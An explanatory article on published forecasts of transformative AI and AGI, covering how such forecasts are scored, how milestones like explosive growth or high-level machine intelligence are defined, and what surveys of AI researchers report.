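# Forecasts of transformative AI for 2025 to 2035, and how they have been scored

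## What is forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Researchers, experienced forecasters, company heads and economists have published estimates of when it will arrive. Many of them instead forecast a related milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all mental work. Much of the probability in these estimates now falls between 2025 and 2035.

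Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, report that forecasts have shifted over about five years from mid-century towards the near term, and that forecasting markets and models of computing power now centre on the 2030s. The shift matters for preparation because a new field of research or a new regulator takes many years to become useful. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they concentrate on safety measures that engineers can add quickly to today's training methods and pass over approaches that might give stronger guarantees but come too late.

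Seven kinds of forecaster have published dates:

- AI researchers, who answer surveys.
- Modellers who extrapolate the growth of computing power, in the best-known case up to an estimate of what the human brain uses.
- Panels of experts and superforecasters (people with top records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions).
- The AI Futures Project, a research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and has revised its dates several times since.
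- The heads of AI companies, who name years in essays and interviews.
- Open surveys, betting markets and websites such as Metaculus, which pools the estimates of anyone who signs up.
- Economists and others who expect slow change, and who mostly forecast growth and jobs.

It is unclear whose forecasts to trust most. Sarma and colleagues write that AI researchers know the subject but have no special skill at forecasting, that superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but lack expertise in AI, and that no data exist for weighting one group against the other. In his 2021 essay *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compared relying on AI researchers alone to asking oil or solar companies to forecast climate change.

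No forecaster has a track record on the arrival of transformative AI, because most of the forecast dates are still in the future. As of December 2026, people do not generally accept that it has arrived, although some commentators hold that AGI is already here. It can also happen only once, so nobody can check a forecaster against earlier arrivals. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions in which the experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed.

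### A forecast is a spread of dates

Scoring is also hard because a serious forecast is a probability distribution over dates. Each year gets a share of the probability, and a last share covers "much later, or never". Adding up the shares to the end of a given year gives the probability of arrival by then. The median is the date at which this running total reaches 50%, and the mode is the most likely year. Forecasters rarely quote an average date, because any probability on "never" makes the average infinite.

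Karnofsky gave transformative AI a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100, so his median was 2060. Quoting only "10% by 2036" makes his forecast sound more alarming than quoting only "2060", though both describe the same belief. If 2036 passes without transformative AI, that will be roughly what he expected, since he gave that outcome a probability of nearly 90%. His three figures imply that the probability rises by about 0.7 percentage points a year up to 2036, 1.7 a year from then to 2060, and 0.4 a year over the rest of the century. If the yearly increase changes smoothly, it peaks somewhere between 2036 and 2060.

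The mode, or most likely year, usually comes before the median, because AI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive very late, which gives the distribution a long right tail. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, published a forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival before about 2027 and another 10% on dates beyond 2050. Reporting 2028 as his prediction would be misleading, because he thinks such AI probably won't have arrived by then. The philosopher Toby Ord has a later median, 2038, but told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in 2026 that he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

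Forecasters also revise their medians, so anyone scoring a forecast has to say which version they are scoring. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028, three months after the group had published its model. The milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

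Some forecasts are conditional. In 2026 the AI Futures Project made explicit that its dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. A probability that assumes no slowdown is different from the forecaster's overall probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to arrival by 2030 if there is no slowdown and 10% if there is one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10%, or 31%. If governments do slow development, the 40% forecast is void, and a scorer can't fairly count it as a miss. But a condition can be partly met. A six-month delay to one company's model might or might not count as a slowdown, and a forecaster who wrote no rule in advance can decide afterwards. Some forecasters also leave conditions unstated. Sarma and colleagues do state that their analysis largely assumes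 continued investment and improvement, and they add that forecasts can affect the outcome by attracting money or prompting regulation. An alarming forecast could therefore lead to a slowdown, and its own condition would no longer hold.

### Two scoring rules

A yes-or-no forecast is easy to score once the answer is known. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number measuring accuracy. Let p be the probability the forecaster gave to "yes", and let y be 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. The Brier score is (p − y)². It is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right, 1 for one who was certain and wrong, and 0.25 for one who answered 50%. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It also starts at 0 but has no upper limit. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation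 and forecast evaluation*, write both scores so that lower is better, and note that the tournament site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic score.

Two forecasters might be asked whether any AI system will score above 90% on a certain test by the end of the year. One gives a probability of 90% and the other gives 60%.

| Forecast | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Logarithmic, if yes | Logarithmic, if no |
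|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Under either rule, the bolder forecaster scores better if the answer is yes and worse if it is no. Over many questions, however, the two rules can rank forecasters differently. Suppose nine of ten questions come out yes. A forecaster who said 99% to all ten has an average Brier score of 0.098 and beats one who said 70% to all ten, who has 0.130. On the logarithmic score, the second forecaster wins with 0.441 to the first's 0.470, because the one miss at 99% adds 4.6 to the first forecaster's total. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such differences in ranking imperfect forecasters can persist even with unlimited data. A scorer has to decide how heavily to penalize overconfidence, and there is no neutral way to do so.

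Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her real belief. Under the Brier score, if she believes the probability is b and states p, her expected penalty is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which simplifies to (p − b)² + b(1 − b). Her choice of p affects only the first term, which is zero only when p equals b. The plain distance between p and y is not a proper rule. Under it, a forecaster who believes 30% has an expected penalty of 0.42 if she states 30% and 0.30 if she states 0%, so she does better by lying. *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (2019) uses the word hedging for reporting something other than one's real belief to get a better score.

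Everyday scoring by "right or wrong" has a milder fault. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that it cannot distinguish between two forecasts on the same side of 50%. A person who said 51% gets the same credit as a person who said 99%. Most public verdicts on AI predictions work like this. Even a proper rule only encourages honesty in people who care about their score. A chief executive raising money or a campaigner seeking attention may care more about other things.

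### What a quiet year tells

Some evidence comes in before the event, because each year without arrival counts a little against forecasters who expected it early. Suppose forecaster A gave 5% to arrival by the end of 2026, forecaster B gave 30%, and the year ends without it. A gave that outcome a probability of 0.95 and B gave it 0.70, so the evidence favours A by a ratio of about 1.36. A reader who began with equal trust in both should now put about 58% on A and 42% on B, which is a small change even though the result looks clear. If the event had happened, the ratio would have been 0.30 to 0.05, or six to one in B's favour.

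If the two forecasters kept giving 5% and 30% for each new year, it would take eight years without the event for the evidence to favour the 5% forecast by a factor of ten. With forecasts of 5% and 10%, it would take more than forty. So a single year without the event gives little reason to mock those who forecast an early arrival, or for sceptics to become more confident.

A forecaster's probabilities also change as time passes without transformative AI arriving, even if she hasn't changed her mind. If she gave a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2026 and 60% by the end of 2030, and it hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, she has to remove the first 30% and scale up the rest. Her probability of arrival by the end of 2030 falls to 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 43%, and her median moves from before the end of 2030 to after it. Headlines about "lengthening timelines" sometimes reflect only this recalculation.

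Karnofsky describes a study that based its forecast mainly on the fact that transformative AI has not yet been built. It considered only how long people have tried and how much effort and computation they have put in. Its central estimates were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, and the last two are well below his own. He took the study as a reason not to be too surprised if transformative AI arrives early. He reasoned that the history of AI is short and investment was growing fast, so the effort that has failed so far is small compared with the effort to come.

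### Scoring predictions along the way

The other way is to score intermediate predictions, the claims about test results, revenue or programming speed that many forecasters published alongside their dates. There are many of these, and they can be checked without a long wait.

Many forecasts concern a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems. MMLU, a multiple-choice test introduced in 2020, covers 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% on it that year, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, compared with about 90% for human experts. After that, the leading models' scores were too close together near the top for the test to distinguish them. Sarma and colleagues also report a sign that some questions had leaked into training data. When researchers hid answer options from GPT-4, it guessed the missing ones correctly 57% of the time. A forecaster can therefore predict a score correctly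 and still be wrong about the ability it was meant to measure.

The time horizon, a measure intended to be closer to real work, is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The evaluation group METR times people on a set of tasks, runs AI systems on the same set, and estimates the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. That horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and has grown faster since. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to what a new hire or a freelancer with little background could do in two hours, not what someone who already knows the project could do. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several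 orders of magnitude. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that the newest models fail few of the group's tasks, which makes the 50% horizon hard to estimate. By April 2026 the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, was warning that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

Scoring the intermediate claims assumes that a forecaster who gets them right is more likely to be right about the main event. This assumption could fail because skill doesn't carry over. Sarma and colleagues note that someone can be well calibrated on next year's test scores and poorly calibrated on a vague event decades away. It could also fail because the milestones stop indicating what they were meant to indicate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that this is already happening.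 Naam found that the length of real tasks AI could handle within OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. This is the right kind of evidence because it tests whether the milestones still indicate what they were meant to, though it covers only four months at one company.

A milestone can show which of two forecasters was more accurate only if their forecasts for it differed. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 might give the same forecast for every benchmark. Both could turn out to be correct, and benchmark results would not show which of them understood the economy better.

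## What "a really big deal" and "a singularity" would mean in measurable terms

People who forecast "transformative AI" or "the singularity" can mean very different events, so a scorer needs to know which one they meant. Most published definitions use a comparison with past revolutions, a growth rate for the world economy, the share of human work that AI could do, or the point at which AI takes over AI research. AI could meet one of these definitions many years before it meets another.

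### Comparison with past revolutions

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The definition concerns effects, so a system that could only read papers, form hypotheses and design experiments would qualify if it sped up technology enough. He conceded that this wording left a lot to judgment and added a longer version, which AI could satisfy in any of three ways:

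- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or over half of all wages.
- It could itself drive the transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky noted that neither version strictly implies the other. By 2021 he was using a looser phrase, AI powerful enough to bring "a new, qualitatively different future", and his probabilities for 2036, 2060 and 2100 refer to that.

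Many readers took the bar for transformative AI to be lower than intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser attributed this to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the two world wars, or the "second and third industrial revolutions". He also warned that the full effects might only be more or less locked in by the forecast date, and not yet have appeared. This makes it hard to judge on that date whether a forecast came true.

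*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares earlier definitions, says it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. Total output is a poor guide, because by that measure the world has already had a bigger and faster transition. The world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840, a common dating of the industrial revolution, but on the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates it more than tripled between 1940 and 1965. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* found writers using "transformative" for anything from effects AI already has to a new industrial revolution, and settled on "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power".

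The statistician Nate Silver proposed a finer scale in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, quotes it at length. Silver borrowed two features from the earthquake scale: each level is ten times as powerful as the one below, and about a tenth as common. Level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, and level 5 is a commercial success that matters within its category. The upper levels are:

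- Level 7: a leading invention of the decade, such as credit cards or social media.
- Level 8: a candidate for technology of the century, such as cars, electricity or the internet.
- Level 9: one of the most important inventions ever, such as fire, the wheel, agriculture or the printing press. Silver adds nuclear weapons because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity.
- Level 10: a technology that begins a new epoch for the planet. His example is AI taking the dominant position from humans, and he also puts other forms of a "technological singularity" here.

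Since Karnofsky's comparison includes agriculture, transformative AI sits at about level 9 or above. Every placement is a judgment, because nobody has a unit for a technology's effect on society as seismologists do for an earthquake's energy. Silver put blockchain in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz thought this absurd, and blockchain lost heavily when he polled his readers on it against various technologies at level 6. He also argued in 2024 that AI was already certain to reach level 8 eventually, though it had not yet mattered as much as the inventions at level 7. A forecast on this scale therefore needs a date for measuring the effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses 2040, and its experts gave a 35% probability to level 8 by then and another 35% to levels 9 and 10 together.

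### Growth of the world economy

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that would raise the growth rate of world output tenfold, from today's 2–3% a year to 20–30%, if people used it wherever it was profitable. She chose tenfold because growth had already accelerated that much, from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of all countries. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tightened this definition by requiring world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, according to competent statistical agencies. This excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 70 and it then returned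 to 95, growth that year would be 36%, but output would still be below its earlier peak.

Cotra's definition differs from both because an AI can meet it without being put to its most productive uses. If governments banned those uses, a powerful AI could meet her definition while growth stayed at 3%. Two forecasters, one using her definition and the other Davidson's, could then agree on every fact but disagree about whether the event had happened.

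The argument for such high growth starts from history. In the figures Davidson uses, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. More ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. That loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and since about 1900 income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year. If AI could replace both workers and researchers, the loop could start again, because an economy can use its output to build more AI much faster than families can raise children.

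Erdil and Besiroglu give a condition for growth to keep accelerating. Suppose that 1% more capital, including AI workers, raises output by β%, and that 1% more research effort eventually raises the level of technology by r%. Growth keeps accelerating if β + r is greater than 1, because doubling all the inputs then more than doubles output. In a well-known estimate, r is 0.32 for the American economy, so β has to be above 0.68. Economists often argue that β should be about 1 once machines can do everything, because a second copy of every factory and worker should produce twice as much.

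They also show that growth could pass 30% without any new ideas. They estimate that if software were as efficient as the brain, running an AI equivalent to one worker would cost about $15,000 a year at 2023 hardware prices. In their model, an economy that invested at least a fifth of its output would then grow explosively, and Western countries have historically saved about that much.

Both calculations assume that AI can replace people across nearly all tasks. If AI could do 90% of the work behind every product at no cost, but the last 10% still took human hours, output per hour could rise at most tenfold, and growth would then slow down again. Regulation, energy and land could also limit growth. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of it at about even. In a RAND simulation, growth is 3.8 percentage points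 higher on average when AI completely replaces people than when it only assists them. Added to 3%, that makes about 7%, which would double output roughly every ten years but is still far below the explosive threshold.

Doubling times make the differences easier to see. If output grows at a rate g, it doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. The table assumes that world growth was 3% until it changed overnight on 1 January 2030, and that each year's total output is published in the middle of the following year.

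| Growth from 2030 | Years to double | Growth reported for 2030 | Rise in output by mid-2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 3% | 8% |
| 10% | 7.3 | 6.5% | 27% |
| 30% | 2.6 | 16% | 93% |

Annual growth compares one year's average output with the previous year's, so the first year shows only about half of a sudden change. If growth jumped to 30% at the start of 2030, the full rate would first appear in the world figure for 2031, published in mid-2032, when the world economy had already nearly doubled. National figures would show the change sooner. The United States publishes a first estimate about a month after each quarter ends, so by late April 2030 it would report growth at an annual rate of about 16%, a clear break from normal growth. A jump to 10% would appear that April as only 6.5%. Economists might reasonably take that for an ordinary boom, since the American economy grew by more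 than 7% in 1984.

### The share of human work

Definitions of this kind depend on what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. One common term is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined as AI that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In a larger survey of AI researchers published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues used a stricter definition, the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked some researchers about the full automation of labour, the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. That should follow almost at once from HLMI, since occupations are made up of tasks.

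AGI has had looser definitions. Karnofsky quoted the 2016 Wikipedia entry, which defined it as a machine that could successfully perform any intellectual task that a human can. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote a much more exact definition for its panel, and added a rule that AGI exists once more than half of the panellists agree that it does.

| Definition | Share of work | Standard | Cost |
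|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | Most professions | Typical human | No limit |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task | Better than human workers | Lower than human workers |
| Transformative AI, by jobs or wages (Karnofsky) | Tasks behind most jobs or over half of wages | Unaided performance | About the same as people |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Up to five times human labour |

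These details can move a forecast by years. If a lawyer costs $100 an hour and an AI does the same work better for $400, the AI meets the institute's cost rule but fails the 2017 one. If robots still can't fix a pipe, HLMI in the 2017 sense hasn't been reached, but the institute's AGI could have been. Because the institute's rule says "every", an AI that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but was only average at one kind of desk job would not count.

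The Centre for Future Generations also lists Microsoft's purely commercial threshold of $100 billion in profit. Accountants could check it easily, but a company could reach it with a popular assistant that replaced very few workers.

### AI research and the singularity

The idea of a singularity goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the word singularity for this in a 1993 essay, by analogy with a point in physics where the known rules fail. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised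 if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without it, but 2030 has not yet passed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), extrapolated the falling price of computing and set the date of the singularity at 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

None of the three gave a test for whether a singularity is under way. Later writers have tried to name a point at which AI takes over its own development. In 2021, Karnofsky described systems that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder is a narrower milestone, because it covers programming but not deciding what to try next.

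Even complete automation of research might not cause an explosion. Ideas tend to get harder to find, so each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to compensate. If AI systems did all the research and nothing else grew, progress would accelerate only if r, defined above, were greater than 1. The estimate of r for the whole American economy is 0.32. At that value, progress from research alone would gradually slow, and an explosion would also need fast growth in chips and factories. The figure for AI software could well be higher. Automation could also be gradual, since going from 90% to 99% automated science might take many years at ordinary rates of growth.

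### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs in economic data that a singularity was approaching. He defines a singularity as a boundary after which rapid improvement in computing and AI makes the rate of economic growth rise rapidly. In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson describes the model from an earlier version of the paper. The number of workers stays constant and capital becomes 10% more effective each year, so growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes.

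This result depends on one assumption, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. Nordhaus set it at 1.25. When the elasticity is above 1, an economy depends less and less on labour as capital grows, but when it is below 1, scarce labour limits output and extra machines add very little. If capital starts with 30% of income and effective capital grows a thousandfold while labour stays fixed, an elasticity of 1.25 means that output grows 24-fold and capital's share rises to 63%. With an elasticity of 0.8, output only triples and capital's share falls to 7%, and output can never grow much more than fourfold, no matter how good the machines become.

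The published paper has six tests:

- Capital should substitute easily for labour, with an elasticity above 1. Most published estimates are below 1.
- Productivity growth should rise. It was slowing.
- Capital's share of income should rise, eventually towards 100%. It was rising, but slowly.
- The stock of capital should rise relative to output. It had been falling.
- Computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. They did, but that was slow too.
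- The growth that official accounts miss should increase. There was no clear sign of this.

Hanson counted four failures out of six, and the magazine Futurism, writing about the 2015 version, counted two of seven indicators as met. According to a forum summary titled *Are we approaching the singularity?*, the conclusion was that there would be no singularity before 2100.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now repeats the exercise every month with three of the tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income, and the share of information capital. It drops substitutability and unmeasured growth because nobody publishes regular figures for them. It also drops the ratio of capital to output, because the lab's researchers think that in an economy run by machines each unit of capital would probably produce more and more, so the ratio would fall. If so,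 one of the tests that Nordhaus counted as failed should count as passed.

The lab tracks twelve indicators. It fits a trend to each one up to 2019, simulates where the series would be if it had stayed flat after 2010, and compares the simulations with the latest one-year average. An average above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one above 80% counts as mild evidence. On 1 July 2026 the lab found strong evidence in two indicators (capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business assets) and mild evidence in four, among them real interest rates and electricity generation. The other six, including output growth and both measures of productivity growth, were neutral, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

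A sceptic might give the two strong results little weight on their own. The lab's own notes support this view, since both series were already rising long before modern AI, and a long upward trend passes the test because the comparison stays flat after 2010. The productivity results matter more, but they also depend on the measure. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that the lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, argued in February 2026 that American productivity growth had roughly doubled in 2025. Five months later, his lab's tracker showed no break from recent levels. One good year can double a low growth rate and still fall within the normal range. The one-year average also delays any signal, since one quarter at 16% after three at 3% gives an average of only about 6%.

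### The yardsticks in December 2026

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) starts from the view that AI will transform the world in many ways and examines which will come first. The definitions already give different results when applied to the end of 2026.

| Yardstick | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change as large as the industrial revolution | Fails | Nothing on that scale shows in output or living standards |
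| Richter level 7 | Passes | AI measurably affects everyday life |
| Richter level 8 | Disputed | AI may be on course for it but hasn't yet matched electricity or the internet |
| Richter level 10 | Fails | Humans are still the dominant species |
| Tenfold growth if used wherever profitable | Probably fails | Nobody can observe growth under full use |
| Growth above 30% a year | Fails | The world economy is growing at about 3% |
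| HLMI, every task | Fails | Much physical work is still beyond machines |
| AGI by the institute's rule | Fails | In spring 2026 the median expert expected agreement around 2050, if it comes this century |
| $100 billion in profit | Fails | No company is known to have earned that from AI models |
| Automated AI research | Partly passes | AI does much of the coding and some of the research, but people still direct it |
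| Nordhaus-style indicators | Mixed | Six of twelve pointed towards transformation in July, two of them strongly |
| Kurzweil's singularity | Still open | His date is 2045 |

### Bets on growth

To make a bet, both sides must write down what would count, and sceptics have often challenged believers to make one. After *AI 2027* came out, a blogger who had given about a 60% chance to the kind of growth it describes offered to bet that American output would grow by 10% in at least one of the next fifteen years. A critic replied that this was a weak offer from someone who expected vast numbers of superhuman AI researchers within a few years. The blogger said he would probably put the chance of 10% growth by 2029 below 50%. The critic then asked what was the lowest probability he found plausible for growth above 10% in 2029, and how much he would bet at those odds. Someone who reposted the economist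 Benjamin Jones's review of Davidson's report has a standing offer to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines or their supposed implications.

Some proposed bets test a different claim from the one in dispute. Another blogger gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a reader offered him three-to-one odds on a fall in knowledge-work employment by the end of that year. But the blogger had also given only a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs within three years of being able to do them. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is about 6%, and even then the jobs might not disappear until 2030.

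Believers also have a reason to refuse bets that look fair. Suppose a woman thinks explosive growth by 2036 is 50% likely and would make her ten times richer, so that an extra dollar would then be worth about a tenth as much to her. If she bets $1,000 at even odds, she has a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a 50% chance of winning something worth $100 to her. She would need to win $10,000 to break even. An observer who saw her insist on ten-to-one odds would infer that she thought the probability was 9%. If she expected money to stop mattering, no odds would be good enough. She would also lose the return on her stake while it was locked up, and $1,000 invested at 7% nearly doubles in ten years.

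Paying the believer first avoids most of this. A sceptic gives her $1,000 now, and she repays a larger sum in 2036 only if explosive growth has not happened. If she discounts future money at 10% a year, she gains from any repayment below about $5,190. A sceptic who gives explosive growth a 5% chance and discounts at 5% gains from any repayment above about $1,710, so both gain from any sum between the two. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky bet this way in 2017 on human extinction. Caplan paid $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if people are still living on the Earth's surface at the start of 2030. The sceptic has to trust the believer to repay years later, though, when she may already have spent the money.

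Interest rates also partly reflect how rich people expect to become. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. Heavy government borrowing can push rates up too. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated the ten-year real interest rate as neutral evidence in one version of its tracker and as mild evidence in the version of 1 July 2026.

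## Surveys of AI researchers

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best-known early poll in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to four groups, including the hundred most cited authors in AI, and 170 people replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to carry out most human professions by 2040. The sample was small, and one group came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose attendees were likely to expect such machines sooner than most people would.

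AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since run a much larger survey four times. In 2016 and 2022 the team invited authors from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and since 2023 it has invited authors from six venues. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found email addresses for 20,066 people, or 92% of the authors. About 1,600 messages bounced, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, which was 15% of those with working addresses. In a pilot, the team offered payment to about a thousand people and none to another thousand, then compared the response rates and offered everyone $50.

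AI Impacts collected the latest survey answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

Each time, the team asked about both HLMI, which covers every task, and the full automation of labour, which covers every occupation.

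| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median date, HLMI | Median date, full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Some articles give 2059 for the 2022 survey. AI Impacts first published that figure and later changed it to 2060 after cleaning the data and correcting its code.

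### From three answers to one curve

Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take until a milestone is 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have happened. The other half estimate the probability that it will happen within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability.

The team then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs, using a curve with two adjustable parameters that starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%. If someone answers 5, 20 and 50 years, a gamma curve can pass very close to all three points. For each future year, the team averages the probabilities on everyone's curves. The published median date, 2047, is the year in which this average reaches 50%, so it need not be close to what a typical respondent wrote.

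*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) used the 2023 answers to test how much these choices matter. A curve with two parameters can't match every set of three points, and some of the fits were poor. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. However, using more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly hardly changed the overall result.

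The choice of average mattered much more. If three people give probabilities of 2%, 10% and 90% for the same year, the mean is 34% and the median is 10%. Answers about full automation of labour were similarly split: for the years 2080 and 2100, one large group gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. The people who expect automation to take centuries lower the mean so much that it doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

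Adamczewski preferred to take the median and pool the questions about tasks and occupations. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He had very little confidence that the median was the better average, but he was much surer that any summary should show how much the respondents disagreed. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

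### How the dates moved

The median date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average over the same fourteen months.

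The next survey may not bring the forecast dates for HLMI forward again. The dates for full automation of labour moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier, and then another 18 years earlier.

On the averaged curve from 2023, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, 20% by 2031 and 50% by 2047, which implies a little under 30% before 2035. If the 2024 curve has the same shape but is compressed to fit its earlier median, the chance before 2035 is about a third. The 2023 respondents gave full automation of labour less than a 10% chance before 2035, since their curve reached 10% only in 2037.

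AI Impacts also asks what would follow HLMI, since it might not transform the world at once. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. Some respondents also rated the argument that AI research done by AI would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. About 29% called it likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and 47% unlikely or quite unlikely. Responses to this question were almost the same in 2016, at 29% and 50% (Grace, Salvatier et al., *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

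### The effect of wording

Respondents give later dates when the team fixes the years and asks for probabilities than when it fixes the probabilities and asks for years. In 2023, answers to the first form implied a 50% chance of HLMI in 34 years (about 2057), compared with 17 years (about 2040) for the second. In the raw answers, the median time to reach a 50% chance was 20 years, but the median probability of HLMI within 20 years was 30%. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) write that they do not know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

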